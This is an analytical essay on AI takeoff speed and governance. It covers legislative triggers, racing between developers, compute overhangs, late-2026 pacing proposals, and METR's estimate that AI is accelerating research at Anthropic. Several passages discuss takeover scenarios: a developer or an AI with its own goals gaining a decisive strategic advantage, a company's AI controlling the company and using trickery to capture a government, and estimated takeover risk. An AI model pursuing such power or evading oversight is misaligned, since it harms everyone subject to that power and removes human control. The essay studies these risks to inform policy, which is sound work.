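Legislators can set themselves a deadline for acting on a steady trend by deciding beforehand what they will do when it reaches a certain point. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing such decisions on evidence that suits the problem. They would tie safety and security measures to what AI can do, especially whether a new ability changes the balance between attackers and defenders. Labour policy can respond to effects economists have observed, such as lost jobs or changes in productivity.

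It makes sense for governments to respond earlier to a model's hacking ability than to its ability to do people's jobs, because the harms arrive at different times. Criminals could use a model that is good at hacking within days of its release, so a government that waited for damage to appear in the statistics would be too late. But a model's ability to do accountancy doesn't show how many accountants will lose their jobs, or when. Clients may prefer people, or cheaper accounting may increase demand. A government that retrained accountants because of a benchmark result could waste the money and prepare them for jobs that AI would do next. Governments can also compensate people after they lose work, which they can't do for people who die in a pandemic.

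In the earlier example, where AI's abilities double every four months, officials have 16 months of warning, but the law takes 18. If the legislature has already passed the law and regulators need only two months to activate it, they have 14 months to spare. The trigger also gives the public and officials an event to react to, much as a lake that fails to freeze makes a slow rise in temperature noticeable.

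Choosing the trigger is difficult. Computing power is easy to measure before training starts, but *Tech Policy Press' Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* warns that developers can keep a model just below the threshold, and that further training can make it much more capable without crossing it. The article recommends using any threshold only to decide which models deserve a closer look, and letting regulators revise it as the technology changes. Testing for dangerous abilities is more direct, but Barnett notes that researchers still can't translate benchmark scores into levels of risk.

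The June executive order created a trigger of this second kind, though only for hacking, and the threshold is classified. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to score just below the limit. But voters and most legislators may never find out that a model has crossed the threshold, so the crossing can't serve as a shared event that helps people act together. Officials can also raise the threshold without having to explain why.

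The United States automatically lengthens unemployment benefits in states where unemployment passes a published threshold. Congress could write a similar rule for occupations in which AI was replacing workers, but it would need better data on why people lose their jobs and would have to pass the rule before the losses began. If AI displaced people in many occupations within a year, benefits designed for an ordinary recession might run out before those people found new work.

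## How each kind of progress changes competition between developers

A law can slow every developer in a country at once. Without one, each company has to weigh the danger of going too fast against the danger of letting a rival get ahead, and its choice depends on how close its rivals are. Gradual, visible progress tends to keep them close, while a secret breakthrough could leave them years behind.

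### Why visible progress keeps leads short

Every public advance shows competitors that something can be done and shows investors that people will pay for it. Google announced its own chatbot less than ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI released its first public reasoning model, an early version of o1, in September 2024, and by the following January the Chinese company DeepSeek had published one that nearly matched o1.

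Developers' leads over one another were still short in November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

A lead limits how much time a cautious leader can buy by acting alone. Suppose a company is six months ahead and halves its pace. Its rival catches up after a year, during which the company makes six months' worth of progress, so the slowdown has delayed the frontier by six months. If the company stops completely, the rival catches up after six months, and the delay is again six months. For a lead of L months and a leader working at a fraction s of its rival's pace:

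**Time bought = L ÷ (1 − s) − sL ÷ (1 − s) = L**

The leading developer can delay its progress, in total, by only as long as its lead before rivals catch up. By Amodei's figures, that is a few months if other American companies keep going, and 6 to 12 months if they all slow down but Chinese developers don't. The limit may be somewhat higher, because rivals that copy the leader will also slow down when it does.

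Many people inside the companies feel this pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. The arithmetic supports their belief about competitive pressure, though the belief is also convenient for people who work at these companies because it makes their rivals responsible for the pace.

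A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone by arguing that AI is more likely to turn out well if Anthropic hurries than if a rival does. As in the earlier example of two developers who each think only the other is careless, if every company reasons this way, they will all hurry, even though most must be wrong about being the safest.

### What a long lead makes possible

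A company that secretly made a discovery worth ten years of progress would have far more room for caution. Unless the idea leaked or someone else found it, the company could spend years testing its system before anyone caught up. Research on races without a finish line suggests that a leader has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows.

But the leader has to know it is ahead, and secrecy hides rivals' progress. The United States built the atomic bomb partly out of fear that Germany would build one first. Even after the Allies learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, the United States kept working on it. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project on grounds of conscience. By then the government had other uses for the weapon, and a company that had spent billions on a breakthrough would probably find other uses for it too.

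A long lead also makes it possible to seize power. Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" means enough superiority over everyone else to take over the world. A developer with that advantage could stop other people from building dangerous AI, perhaps on behalf of the United Nations, or it could rule them, and nobody else could force it to choose the first option. If the developer's AI had goals of its own, the AI might make that choice instead of the developer.

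### How a jump weakens the usual reasons to be careful

Companies in most industries have selfish reasons to make their products safe. A carmaker that sells faulty brakes loses customers, pays damages and attracts regulators' attention. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that customers and courts would have much less influence over a developer if progress were discontinuous.

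Askell and colleagues imagine a company that suddenly has tools for cyberattack and defence more than a decade ahead of everyone else's. It could gain more by undermining competitors or seizing resources than by selling a product, so customer satisfaction would hardly matter. People could sue the company for an accident only if the accident was not catastrophic, the law had kept up with the technology, and a court could still enforce its judgment. Askell and colleagues conclude that safety measures put in place in advance, such as industry self-regulation or international oversight, may work better than penalties afterwards.

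That is a good reason to prefer gradual progress, provided it is also fairly slow. Askell and colleagues note that courts and regulators may be unable to keep up with rapid progress, even if it is continuous and no company gets far ahead. Customers and courts also put little pressure on companies to make their models safe, whatever the speed of progress. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, many of the people it harms may not be customers, and a large enough disaster would cost more than the company could pay.

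Close competition also gives companies a reason to spend less on safety. A company that does so to move faster gains on its rivals, who then have to do the same to catch up. They can all end up in roughly their original order, but with more dangerous products. Askell and colleagues think this could continue until winning was barely worth anything to the winner. Drug companies also profit from being first, but regulators, courts and customers together prevent them from cutting safety below a certain level. The pressure would also be weaker if being first mattered less. Companies that enter a market late can often copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes.

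Companies are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust one another, all gain from cooperating and all lose if cooperation fails. It also helps if a company that breaks its promise gains little and does little harm to the companies that kept theirs. Gradual progress helps with the last two conditions, because a company that cheats during one small step gets only slightly ahead.

Gradual progress also gives companies more chances to punish rivals that cheat on safety. Suppose a company gains 5 points by skipping its safety tests once, but its rivals then stop testing too, and it loses 2 points in every later round. Over seven more rounds it loses 14 points, far more than it gained. If a single breakthrough will decide everything, there are no later rounds and the company keeps all 5 points. The threat weakens as the end approaches, and companies that knew which model would be the last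 could expect one another to cheat on it. Askell and colleagues suggest that very fast progress would also make development more like a single round.

Amodei hopes that competition can improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Such imitation suits gradual progress because it takes time and needs several companies of similar strength. But Amodei admits that this "race to the top" works best for the leading company, and that Anthropic also speeds up the field by staying ahead. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Anthropic's lead makes others race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, which is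 a bad trade-off if even the best company's safety is inadequate.

### When a lead of a few months might be enough

If progress is gradual and leads are short, one project seems unlikely to overpower everyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo disputed this in 2019. He accepted, for the sake of argument, a forecast that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. During and after the Industrial Revolution, he argued, a great power with technology thirty years ahead of everyone else's could have conquered the world. Steam-powered iron ships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by about 1860. At ten times the speed, a three-year lead should be enough, and at a hundred times, a lead of less than four months should be.

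Technology companies often have leads of that length. Kokotajlo thought the leading AI project could keep or even extend its lead by hiding its discoveries, since spies and departing employees would not spread them 10 to 100 times as fast. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still tested its first bomb four years after the United States did.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 30 useful ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival discovers ten a month, so the lead is three months. If published research then makes everyone ten times as fast, the rival discovers a hundred ideas a month and catches up in nine days. To stay three months ahead, the leader would need 300 secret ideas.

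The lead shrinks because most of the acceleration comes from outside the leading company. Kokotajlo compares competing projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If every project relies on its own discoveries, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind provides 90% of the acceleration for both cars, the distance hardly grows, and at motorway speed the second car covers it in much less than three seconds.

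The correction is less reassuring in 2026 because companies now use unreleased models in their research, so more of each company's acceleration comes from within the company. Even in the review, Kokotajlo thought that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. However, rival companies' models scored similarly on broad tests in November 2026. No company had therefore turned its private research into a large public lead yet, though one could still have a lead in unreleased models.

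Paul Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but didn't think a company could. He argued that a company needs chips, energy and other firms' technology, and that one that refused to trade would fall behind companies that traded. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to defeat a government in a war if it could use AI to help it gain control of one through lobbying, activism and trickery. He usually imagines that the company's own AI has already taken control of the company.

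### The case for arriving early and slowly

Some people who want a gradual takeoff think developers should move quickly beforehand. In its 2023 statement of plans for AGI, OpenAI said that many of its staff thought AGI would be safest if it arrived soon and then improved slowly. These people think a takeoff in the distant future is less likely to be gradual, because a stockpile of unused chips and ideas, which researchers call an "overhang", would build up in the meantime. If the later takeoff were equally gradual, everyone would probably prefer it.

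A pause could produce a jump. Suppose that more chips and better methods each triple the effective computing power of the largest training runs every year, for a combined ninefold increase. Governments then ban larger runs for two years.

| What continues during the ban | Increase available when it ends | Jump if developers use it all at once | Delay to later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and research | 81-fold | 2 years of progress | None |
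| Chip production only | 9-fold | 1 year of progress | 1 year |
| Neither | None | None | 2 years |

In each case, the jump and the delay add up to two years. If training alone stops, the ban only removes the intermediate models that people could have learned from. If chip production and research stop as well, the ban delays progress by two years. A government could lift the ban in stages, allowing a threefold increase every six months, so that progress resumed at its old pace without a jump.

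The table probably overstates the overhang. Companies that can't train larger models may earn less and buy fewer chips. A government could also restrict chip production directly, since chips depend on a fragile supply chain that runs through a few countries. And hurrying uses existing chips but also leads to more being built, because successful models attract the money to build them.

Ideas are harder to restrict than chips. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in AI's capabilities. A large stockpile of methods could therefore build up under a ban that left researchers free to work. But Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so limiting the chips for experiments would also slow the stockpile's growth.

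Another premise is that developers can cooperate more easily now than later. In 2023 there were only a handful of frontier companies, all of them Western, and most said they took the dangers seriously. Later there might be more companies, with more money at stake and less interest in safety. But rapid progress helps attract new competitors, so a company that speeds up to take advantage of the small number of developers also helps increase that number. By late 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both calling for limits, as one would expect from this premise, but they had not agreed on any.

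The argument also relies on the earlier claim that time during a takeoff is worth more than time before it. A rough estimate sometimes used in this debate is that a six-month pause now takes away three months later, because developers return to larger computers but have missed some progress in methods. The pause would then be worthwhile unless a month near the end was worth more than two months now. A later month might well be worth that much if hundreds of researchers used it to study how dangerous systems behave. It would be worth much less if competition was by then so intense that companies spent all their spare time improving their models.

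This was an argument for moving quickly in 2023, but in late 2026 it may be an argument for slowing down. Several forecasters now expect AI to match the best human researchers in 2027. If they are right, the months that are most valuable under this argument have already begun, and a company that keeps accelerating is no longer saving time for later.

### Why gradual progress may not be safer

Gradual progress gives more people time to build powerful AI. If one careful project has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of ten equally careful projects causes one is about 26%, assuming their risks are independent. Having several projects makes it harder for any one to seize power, and they may catch one another's mistakes. But even if the first powerful system is safe, it may not prevent somebody else from building a dangerous one. Its owners might also keep changing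 its goals until it becomes dangerous.

People may also become less worried as AI improves. Every new model that doesn't cause a disaster makes the warnings about it look exaggerated, whether or not the next model will be safe. As businesses and governments come to rely on AI, switching it off becomes more disruptive. People have given up technologies before, but mostly when the harm was visible and continuing or when they lost little by doing so. AI could also put many people out of work well before it surpasses humans at everything. Governments might then be dealing with unrest when they most needed to concentrate on safety.

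Gradual progress also gives companies that profit from one stage time to influence the rules for the next. TIME found that OpenAI had told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out earlier wording that could have treated general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. OpenAI had a reasonable case, since GPT-3 had been in use for two years without a major safety problem. But because weaker models come first, companies can often make such a case for light rules, which may still be in force when stronger models arrive. After a sudden breakthrough, the discoverer might have more power over a government than any lobbyist, but it would have had less time to build a large base of customers and investors who share its interests.

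Gradual progress still lets people learn from weaker systems and gives them several chances to change course. Whether these advantages outweigh the extra competitors and the growing dependence comes down largely to whether developers can slow down when they learn something alarming. Events in late 2026 provide some evidence about whether they can.

### Attempts to slow down in late 2026

In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to improve their models' abilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. He also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before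 using it in research on making later models more capable. He wants a law requiring all developers to wait, starting at 60 to 90 days.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay. The median estimate is that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic delayed only one training run, and its researchers could keep looking for better methods and running experiments in the meantime.

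Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where rivals are a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, it is nearly half the lead, measured by product release dates. But Anthropic's research continued during the delay, so its staff lost far less than six weeks of progress. That protects Anthropic's position, and it also keeps the benefit to the world small. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how much a company would sacrifice to slow the frontier. It may still have been worthwhile for its stated purpose, because six weeks of security work could prevent somebody from stealing the model.

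The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to a 14-day period throughout the takeoff, it would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and those for the longer period assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements.

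*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but neither waiting period would delay superintelligence that long.

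But four months could matter to a government that was nearly ready. In the earlier example where AI's abilities double every four months, a law that took 18 months came into force two months late. With four extra months between the alarm and the danger, it would come into force two months early, but with only the 14-day wait it would still be late. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström decided that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

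Lifland also thinks that even a much stricter American law would not make the risk very small, because doing so would take years of slower progress and the United States is not years ahead of China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks fail and China is determined to race, he wants American developers to resume as slowly as they can without losing to China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

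On the day Amodei announced his delay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before each step beyond them. They suggest measuring this by how well a model predicts text after pretraining, as Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier. Developers would promise not to pass an agreed score until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

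### What rivals would have to see

A company that slows down only if others do too needs a way to check that they have. Each proposal requires different evidence.

| Proposal | Estimated effect | What rivals would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of at least six weeks to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities 2–3 days later | When large training runs start, and what the chips do in the meantime |
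| 14-day wait before using each new frontier model in capabilities research | Superintelligence 37 days later | When training finished, and which models researchers have used since |
| The same with a 60-day wait | Superintelligence 126 days later | The same records, over a longer period |
| Shared limits on text prediction | No published estimate | Scores on the same text, and how much training follows pretraining |

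Outsiders can't confirm any of this from a company's public products. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That is some protection against an outright lie, but employees may not object to a flattering description of the company's normal schedule.

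Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Independent evaluators inside the company would monitor the figures. Records of computing power could show whether a pretraining run had stopped and what the chips were being used for instead. To check that a company was observing a waiting period, evaluators would also need to know which model each research team was using.

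Developers can forecast a model's text-prediction score before they finish training it, so they would know in advance if a planned run was likely to cross a limit on that score. The score also reflects improvements in methods that a limit on computing power would miss. A commenter quoted in Mowshowitz's article on OpenAI's proposal considers text prediction a much better basis for limits than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently.

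But companies' scores are not directly comparable. Models divide text into short pieces called tokens, and the usual score is the average error per token. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which makes its scores look better. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total error of 1,300 units. A model that divides the passage into 1,300 tokens scores 1.0, while one that divides it into 1,950 scores 0.67 and appears to have passed a limit of 0.70. Developers could solve this by dividing the total error by the number of characters instead, but they would also have to use the same test passages and keep them out of everyone's training data.

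The problems Kaplan raises are harder to fix. Pretraining scores leave out what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. A company that had reached the limit could put its computing power into reinforcement learning and keep improving its models without changing the score. The limit would therefore push companies towards training that the score doesn't measure. Kaplan also considers the score easy to manipulate. For example, a developer might leave most code out of pretraining so that the model does badly on a test made of code, then teach it to program later. Kaplan nevertheless published Anthropic's record and offered to work on shared measures.

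Rivals can also learn from any such measure how far ahead the leader is. A company may hurry if it learns it is two weeks behind, while one that is two years ahead can slow down without losing its lead. The companies could limit what they learn about each other by showing the exact figures only to evaluators, who would tell the others whether everyone was within the limit. A secret breakthrough would be hardest to detect, because a new method might improve a model without affecting any of the measures the companies had agreed to check.

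The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can't tell anyone what Chinese developers are doing. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's policy plan, which Kokotajlo discussed on a Lawfare podcast, proposes that the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to each other so that neither feels it has to race. Amodei notes that the White House has so far taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither country could use such a hotline to check whether the other had stopped training a model.

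## What happens to warning time when AI speeds up AI research

The waiting periods that Amodei proposes cover only the use of a new model for research on better models, because gains from that use lead to further gains. An AI system that finds a cheaper way to train AI gives its developer a better system next time, which can then look for an even cheaper way, whereas a system that drafts contracts does little to improve its successor. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. It resembles Good's intelligence explosion, except that no machine has to redesign itself overnight. It can begin in a laboratory that still employs hundreds of people, with AI doing a little more of their work each month.

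### How the loop runs, and when it fades

In Davidson's framework, a model's ability depends on how much computing its developer can afford and how efficiently the developer's methods turn that computing into ability. Researchers improve the methods by having ideas, writing code and running experiments. When AI takes over some of those tasks, the methods improve faster. Better methods produce more capable AI and let the same chips run more copies of it. The new AI then takes over more of the tasks.

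Diminishing returns push the other way. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further one takes more work. The loop speeds up only if the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the research. Economists express this with a number, r, which is how many times the methods' efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling the efficiency also doubles the AI workforce. Then:

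**Time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r − 1)**

If r is 1, the extra workers exactly make up for the extra difficulty, and every doubling takes the same time. Each doubling takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months, AI's abilities double whenever efficiency does, and danger begins after four doublings, as in the earlier examples.

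| r | First four doublings | Next four doublings | Result for an 18-month law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 months | 120 years | 6 years early |
| 1 | 24 months | 24 months | 6 months early |
| 1.2 | 20.4 months | 12.8 months | 2 months early |
| 2 | 15.4 months | 3.8 months | almost 3 months late |

Progress is continuous in every row. Even when r is 2, each improvement builds on a slightly smaller one, and no single discovery is worth years of earlier work. But the eighth doubling then takes about 16 days, so a legislature could track progress perfectly and still have no time to respond to the second half of the curve.

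Nobody knows r well. In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden put the middle estimate for AI software at about 1.2, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both a loop that fades at once and one faster than any in the table. It is hard to separate researchers' contribution to past progress from that of their growing supply of chips. This matters because AI systems doing research also need chips for their experiments. If experiments count for as much as labour and the stock of chips is fixed, doubling the AI workforce raises research effort by only 41%, and the loop speeds up only if r is above 2. Returns should also fall eventually, as methods approach their limits.

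### The work that AI can't yet do

Until AI can do all of the research, the tasks left to people limit how fast the research can go. Suppose a project consists of tasks done one after another, and AI does its share a hundred times as fast as people would.

| Share of the work that AI does | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 4.8 |
| 90% | 9.2 |
| 99% | 50 |
| 100% | 100 |

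Automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed of research, while automating the last tenth multiplies it by about eleven. If AI's share of the work rose by the same amount each month, research would speed up modestly for a long time and then very quickly. Sceptics are right that a small share of work left to people can limit the speedup, since a project with 10% left for people can never go more than ten times as fast as before, but that limit lasts only until AI can do the remaining work too.

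That remainder currently seems to be mostly judgment. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success takes a long time to confirm, as it does when someone chooses a new research direction. In METR's November tests, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Patel thinks AI research is easier to check than it looks. He points out in his reply to critics that researchers can measure how well a model predicts unseen text, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing a measure a model can't cheat on is most of the work of making AGI. Patel's best evidence is a study he paid for, which compared the training data and model designs available between 2019 and 2026. The data explained more of the progress than the designs did, and it had improved mainly because researchers filtered it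 better and generated more of it artificially. An AI system could do that work without expertise in medicine or law. However, the study used public data sets, and companies' own data may have improved for other reasons.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best evidence on how far the feedback loop has progressed comes from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal figures on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

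METR relied publicly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani (2026) described this for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, as making as much progress in one year as in the previous two. Other defensible ways of analysing the data gave speedups of between 1.1 and 2.9 times. If task lengths sped up by the same factors, the 24 months of warning in the earlier example would shrink to 12.6 months, with a range of 8 to 22, and the 18-month law could be anywhere from four months early to ten months late.

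When METR included other developers' models, the acceleration was only 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR's result also depends on models that outsiders can't use. Mowshowitz notes that if only public models are counted, a single jump with Mythos could explain the data.

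METR is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, or roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9. This attribution matters more than the speed, because only an acceleration that comes from AI is likely to compound. It is also the hardest part for readers to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for it. METR found no limit, such as a shortage of data or chips, that was about to stop the acceleration. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

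There are other reasons for caution. The scores cover well-specified tasks that a computer or another model can grade, and Anthropic's models now get nearly everything right on many of the tests. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

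### How much faster the researchers must be

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in the researchers' own work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's figure to estimate the size of that change. Cotra works for METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Capabilities grow partly because companies use more computing and partly because their methods improve. If computing keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all of the extra speed. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. For the total to double from two units to four, methods must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

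Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so they can't improve methods through labour alone. If labour and experiments matter equally, making discoveries two to three times as fast on the same chips requires four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace requires even more labour after some months. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times the labour, as if everyone at Anthropic had ten days to work for each day that passed outside.

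Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which agrees well with the estimate but only weakly confirms it. In METR's early 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI has improved greatly since then, but people may still be bad at judging their own productivity. Each step of Cotra's calculation also multiplies the uncertainty in the one before. If the true acceleration at Anthropic is 1.4 instead of 1.9, the same steps give a labour speed-up of only about three times before the allowance for harder ideas.

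The calculation does show why progress would not naturally stay at twice the old pace. Since each improvement is harder to find than the last, and the human workforce grows no faster than before, AI has to contribute more and more just to hold the new pace. The speedup fades if AI's contribution stops growing. If the contribution grows faster than the difficulty does, progress speeds up again, and Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year.

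### Crossing a threshold that nobody can see

Anthropic had decided in advance what would count as a warning. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company crosses it when its models' capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause.

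In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports, however, that the confidential version gave a central estimate of just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the twofold threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a document for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's figures that Anthropic had already met it.

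The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless when the uncertainty runs from 1.5 to 2.8, yet it determined whether the public read that Anthropic was below its own warning level. When an estimate rises smoothly and has wide error bars, it doesn't cross a threshold on any particular day, so a company can honestly keep saying that it hasn't quite reached the threshold. An official who relied on the August statement would have learned of the possible crossing on 5 November, when the models in question had existed for almost four months. Because progress was nearly twice as fast as before, about seven months of progress at the old pace took place in that time.

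Companies and governments could avoid some of this by acting when the plausible range first includes the threshold, rather than when the central estimate passes it. They would get more false alarms, but the alternative is to wait for precision that METR could not reach in eleven weeks inside the company. Kaplan wrote in December that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and that oversight will do little unless somebody notices the process early.

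### A sevenfold acceleration with a duller explanation

OpenAI's pretraining record appears to show an even more dramatic change. Its models' error at predicting text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. Cotra and Denain obtained that figure by fitting two straight lines, which meet in February 2026, to the models' scores, leaving out one unreleased internal model. A fit like this can show that the slope changed, but not why.

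In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers an explanation that has little to do with AI doing research. By this account, OpenAI struggled for about two years to make its pretraining runs larger. It then solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and quickly scaled up on chips it had been unable to use well. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. The commenter doesn't claim to be certain but thinks other explanations should have to beat this one.

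The scores fit that story fairly well. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 in March 2023, and OpenAI had reached about 0.76 by roughly September 2026. Over the whole period, the score fell by about 0.04 a year, twice the slow rate and about a quarter of the fast one. Some of the sevenfold acceleration may come from splitting one uneven stretch of progress into a very slow period and a very fast one.

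The measurements may also be flawed. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its test text is a small sample. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Broader measures show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report, describes a METR note of 5 December on the puzzle. METR suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing more text before they answer, so an improvement in the base model need not raise scores on finished tasks by the same amount. METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research.

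So the OpenAI record is poor evidence that the loop has begun, and it doesn't confirm what METR found at Anthropic. The models of 2027 will help settle the question. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the error should soon fall more slowly again, but if AI is driving the improvement, the error should keep falling at the new pace or faster. In the meantime, the backlog explanation shouldn't reassure officials much, because even under that explanation real abilities arrived sooner than the old trend predicted.

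### How far people expect the loop to go

Christiano, for years the leading defender of gradual takeoff, now considers a very fast one quite likely. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview published on 16 November, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do nothing to slow down. He thought the risk of an AI takeover within the year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if companies went ahead at full speed. He heads the non-profit Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking for himself.

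*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that automation could rapidly increase both the quality and the quantity of the labour in AI research. He sees very little chance that such a transition would look smooth, and he doubts that the companies' risk assessment and governance are mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong.

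Christiano can hold this view without giving up his account of how inventions happen. Many competitors could still be making many small improvements, only much faster, but the long run-up he expected in 2018 would be missing. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. That four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy grows by about 3%. If superintelligence arrived before the end of 2027 and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by his definition. He still thinks superintelligence is about twice as likely as not to take longer than a year.

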